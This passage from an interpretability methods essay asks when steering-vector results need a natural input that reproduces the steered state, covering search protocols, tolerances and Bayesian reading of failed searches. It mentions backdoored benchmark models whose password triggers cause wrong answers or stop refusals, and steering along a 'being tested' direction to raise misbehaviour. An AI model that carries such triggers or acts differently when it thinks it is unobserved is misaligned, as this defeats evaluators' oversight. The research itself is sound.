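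The premise holds if "close enough" refers to how the model uses the activation. An experiment by Shih and colleagues shows why this matters. In their state-tracking model, a small set of directions held one bit of the state, and writing the opposite bit there changed the next state as predicted in 80% of cases. A function vector did so in 64%. Although both interventions often produced the predicted output, the median cosine similarity between their internal changes was only 0.25, and just 6% to 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the directions that held the bit. Shih and colleagues caution that later layers might still convert one change into the other, or that the model might also hold the state elsewhere.

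They made a similar comparison on word tasks, keeping the task the same but changing which label stood for which answer. The unmodified models followed the new labels, while part of the steering effect stayed attached to the old ones. This is good evidence that steering did not work as an ordinary prompt does, and they got it by comparing the steered run with prompts they already had, without searching for a reproducing input.

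### Evidence that does not need an input

That experiment also counts against the third premise, the weakest of the three. Researchers can check whether an activation is statistically typical, steer along a curve fitted to natural activations as Wurgaft and colleagues do, or test the later layers with HPC. Grant and colleagues think a sufficiently large set of intervention tests will be enough for many practical projects. They recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and checking whether the effect depends on context.

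Each of these has limits. Activations that are typical one at a time may never occur together in any run. HPC misses almost all pathways that keep every neuron within its natural range. Liu and Chen also calculated those ranges from the same template sentences they intervened on, so "natural" in their experiments means natural for a narrow family of sentences. They note that a held-out set would be a stricter reference. Finally, no set of tests can cover every context.

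A reproducing input closes the first of these gaps, since all the activations in its run occur together. But it matches the synthetic state only to within a tolerance, and a hidden pathway may respond to the remaining difference. A researcher who has found such an input therefore still has to compare the later layers.

The third premise holds for one claim, that text can put the model into this state. Statistics can make that claim plausible, but only a text that produces the state can demonstrate it. For a claim about the mechanism, a reproducing input is strong evidence, but it is one of several kinds. The argument therefore justifies asking for some evidence from natural runs, but it justifies requiring a reproducing input only when the claim is about which states text can produce.

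### Whether an input makes the experiment redundant

When a claim is about prompts, a researcher who has found an input that reproduces the steered state can study the model on that input without steering, because a prompt that produces the behaviour is itself the evidence for the claim.

A reproducing input is not enough to establish a claim about mechanism, because a new input changes thousands of activations at once. It shows that a state occurs and which behaviour goes with it, but not which part of the state causes that behaviour. An intervention can change one part while holding the others fixed. The task-vector experiments on translation needed both patching and matching prompts.

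The synthetic state can also help find the input. Akar's search for German suffixes, for example, worked better when it targeted steered activations than when it targeted a German opening phrase. Once the search had found a suffix, the steering vector was no longer needed as evidence.

### The cost of a rule

Strictly requiring a reproducing input would block some true claims, because a search can fail even when such an input exists. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their own searches do not rule out a matching prompt, since the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length.

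Searching also takes a lot of compute. With Akar's settings, the search for a single request evaluates 128,000 candidate suffixes, and the largest main model had only four billion parameters. If journals required a reproducing input for every steering result, few groups outside the large companies could publish on large models.

Lin and Liu answer three objections to their own, much less demanding rule. The first is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that authors can avoid the rule by describing their results without causal language. The second is that formal disclosure is premature. They reply that the rule only requires authors to disclose assumptions their interventions already depend on. The third is that authors will write boilerplate, and Lin and Liu can only recommend that reviewers distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones.

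Researchers who must produce a reproducing input can meet the requirement without a close match by loosening the tolerance until some input passes. They should therefore set the tolerance before they search. The penalty for failure should also be mild, or researchers will have a reason not to search at all. Those who find no input could still publish their claim about the effect and report the failed search with it.

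### A test assembled from published parts

There seems to be no published standard for confirming a synthetic activation with an input. The closest thing is ContextBench, in which Graham and colleagues set standard tasks for finding fluent prompts. But its scores measure how strongly a prompt activates a feature or changes an answer, not whether it reproduces a whole state. Most of the parts of a test do exist, and Akar's German vector for Gemma 2 2B can serve as the example:

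1. State the claim, the inputs it covers and what would count against it. The claim might be that Gemma uses this direction to choose the language of its answer when a user asks for German.
2. Fix the sites, the distance measure and the tolerance. Akar compared squared L2 distances at the template tokens just before the response, in layers 10, 14, 18 and 22, but set no tolerance. One could come from paraphrases, by measuring how far apart the activations for "Answer in German" and "Please reply in German" are.
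3. Measure the search on held-out natural states. The researcher records the activations that known prompts produce, gives the search only the activations, and counts how often it finds an input within the tolerance.
4. Search for an input that reproduces the synthetic state, with the same settings and the same budget.
5. Run the best candidate through the unmodified model as real tokens, and measure the distance again.
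6. Compare the candidate's run with the steered run, both in behaviour and in the activity of later layers.
7. Report every attempt, including failures, with the smallest distance reached and the success rate from step 3.

Step 3 should also test the search on steered states, which can at best have a near match, whereas a natural state always has an exact one. Heyman and Vandeputte's interventions could supply such targets, because one of them brought the model closer to a prompted state than the states produced by equivalent instructions were to each other. If the search finds no prompt for that steered state, it has missed one that is known to exist.

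Models with planted triggers are another source of known answers, and ContextBench includes ten of them. Three give wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contains a password of one to three words, such as "blooming flower", and others stop refusing harmful requests after a password of five to 11 tokens. Graham and colleagues use these models to test whether a search can find the trigger from the behaviour. A researcher could instead record the activations on a prompt with the trigger and use them as the search target.

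Searches should run several times because their success rate can vary with the random seed. When Akar repeated an experiment on Gemma using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, the success rate rose from 53% to 70%, but it varied at least as much between random seeds.

Step 5 includes a second measurement because a researcher may want to make the candidate readable. After the search had finished, Akar had a larger model rewrite one shared suffix as fluent text. Gemma still answered in German 70% of the time with GPT-5.5's rewrite, but never with Llama 3.1 8B's. Rewriting halfway through and then resuming the search worked better, with 97% success on new requests for the GPT-5.5 version, but the resumed search does not preserve fluency. The distance to the target changed sharply when the suffix was rewritten, so a readable version may still produce the behaviour but no longer match the target.

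For step 6, the researcher should change the context and see whether both runs respond in the same way, as Shih and colleagues did with the labels. The later layers need a separate comparison, for instance by clamping their neurons in the steered run to the values from the candidate's run. Scores for such comparisons can be unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one configuration on a different GPU, several of their detection scores changed by up to 0.21. Distance alone is also insufficient here, since Akar found that searches against refusal ended about as close to their targets as searches for German but reproduced the behaviour much less reliably.

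### How much a failed search proves

The success rate from step 3 determines what a failure means. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that an input within the tolerance exists, and let $r$ be the share of existing inputs that the search finds. If the researcher checks every candidate by running it, the search never accepts a false match. It can then fail in two ways: an input exists and the search misses it, or there is none. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input exists after a failed search is

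$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{p\,(1 - r)}{p\,(1 - r) + (1 - p)}$$

If 1,000 of 2,000 synthetic states have a reproducing input, a search that finds 97.5% of existing inputs will fail on 25 of those 1,000 states. It will also fail on the 1,000 states that have no such input, so a reproducing input exists for 25 of the 1,025 failures, or about 2%.

The next table applies the formula to four success rates that Słowikowski and Majewski measured when they recovered prompts from GPT-2 Small's hidden states. The last three columns give the probability that an input exists given that a search failed, for three starting values of $p$.

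| Search and text | Inputs found | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 50% | $p$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy, web text | 97.5% | 0.3% | 2% | 18% |
| Baseline, web text | 66.9% | 4% | 25% | 75% |
| Fast, web text | 35.0% | 7% | 39% | 85% |
| Fast, Wikipedia | 10.0% | 9% | 47% | 89% |

Starting from even odds that a reproducing input exists, if the best search fails, it is nearly certain that none does, but if the fast search on Wikipedia text fails, the odds barely change. The starting probability $p$ matters as much as the quality of the search, and nobody has a good estimate of it. For an exact match to a vector added at every position, the theorems of Mishra and colleagues imply that $p$ is practically zero, so there is no point in searching. For a near match, $p$ depends on the tolerance, and even odds are only a convenient starting point.

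These success rates also overstate how well the same searches would work on a steered state. In Słowikowski and Majewski's tests, every target had an exact match, so the error fell to rounding level as soon as a token was right, and the search could settle each token before moving to the next. When the best match is only a near one, no such drop in error shows that a token is right. The best matching prompt may not begin with the token that gives the closest match at the first position, and a search that picks the closest token at each position can end up with the original prompt, as it usually did for Mishra and colleagues.

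The search was also given the length of the prompt and a target for every position. A prompt that imitates steering may need an added instruction of unknown length, and a researcher who steers at one site has only one target.

A failed search is weaker evidence that no input exists when prompts are longer. The test prompts had ten tokens, and Słowikowski and Majewski found that the optimisation became harder at later positions. Even if the difficulty stayed constant, a search that recovers 97.5% of ten-token prompts would recover only about $0.975^{10}$, or 78%, of 100-token prompts. If an input was as likely as not to exist before the search, a failure would then leave an 18% chance that one exists, compared with 2% for ten-token prompts. SIPIT did recover 100-token prompts from GPT-2 without error, but it also depends on exact matches.

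Repeating a failed search helps only if it failed by chance. After ten failures of a search that finds 35% of inputs, the chance that an input exists is about 1% if the runs are independent. If the search misses the same 65% of inputs every time, the chance is 39%, the same as after one failure. Słowikowski and Majewski's results suggest that the second case applies, at least in part. When their search got a token wrong, the right token typically never reached the top of the candidate list, however many steps the search took. A researcher can find out which case applies by running the search several times on the same natural states.

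If 100 out of 100 tests succeed in step 3, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

### What each kind of claim should need

An effect claim should not need a reproducing input. It needs a clear statement of the inputs and interventions it covers and, if it attributes the effect to a particular direction, a comparison with other directions of the same length. Shih and colleagues made that comparison for their function vectors. In Llama, only the task's own vector substantially restored the right answer. In Qwen, the task's vector produced 54% of the reference gain, but three other directions of the same length, one from a different task, produced 61% to 67%. A random direction produced 18%. The Qwen result therefore supports the claim that a large push in any of several directions helps, but not that the task's own direction is special.

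Researchers making a mechanism claim should have to show that the unmodified model uses the proposed route on natural inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, similarly advises weakening a claim about a feature if it fails a check of the natural pathway, even if the feature's label and the effect of steering both look right. A fluent input that reproduces the relevant part of the state, with matching activity in the later layers, is strong evidence that the model uses the route. A researcher without such an input can still support the claim with interventions that stay within natural ranges and with tests across many contexts, but should say that these have not ruled out pathways that keep every neuron in its normal range. If the only evidence is that steering works, the researcher should make an effect claim instead.

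A claim that a prompt can produce a behaviour needs a prompt that does so in the unmodified model, whatever internal state it produces. The prompt can be gibberish if the claim is about attackers. If the researcher also claims that text can put the model into the steered state, they should be required to provide an input that reproduces that state within a tolerance set in advance, because nothing else can establish the claim. If a search fails, the researcher should report the failure with the measured success rate, and should not conclude that users can't get the behaviour.

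Claims about deployment need the most evidence. One reproducing input shows that a behaviour can happen, but not how often such inputs occur in actual use. The evidence should therefore come from a range of realistic inputs that bring the unmodified model to the relevant part of the steered state, for instance low activation along the direction that represents being tested. The behaviour should also change on these inputs as it did under steering. Without such inputs, a rise in misbehaviour under steering is a good reason to build more realistic tests, but not an estimate of how the model will behave in use. A developer who wants to cite a lack of misbehaviour under steering in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) should be just as cautious, because the vector may not have changed how the model interpreted the situation.
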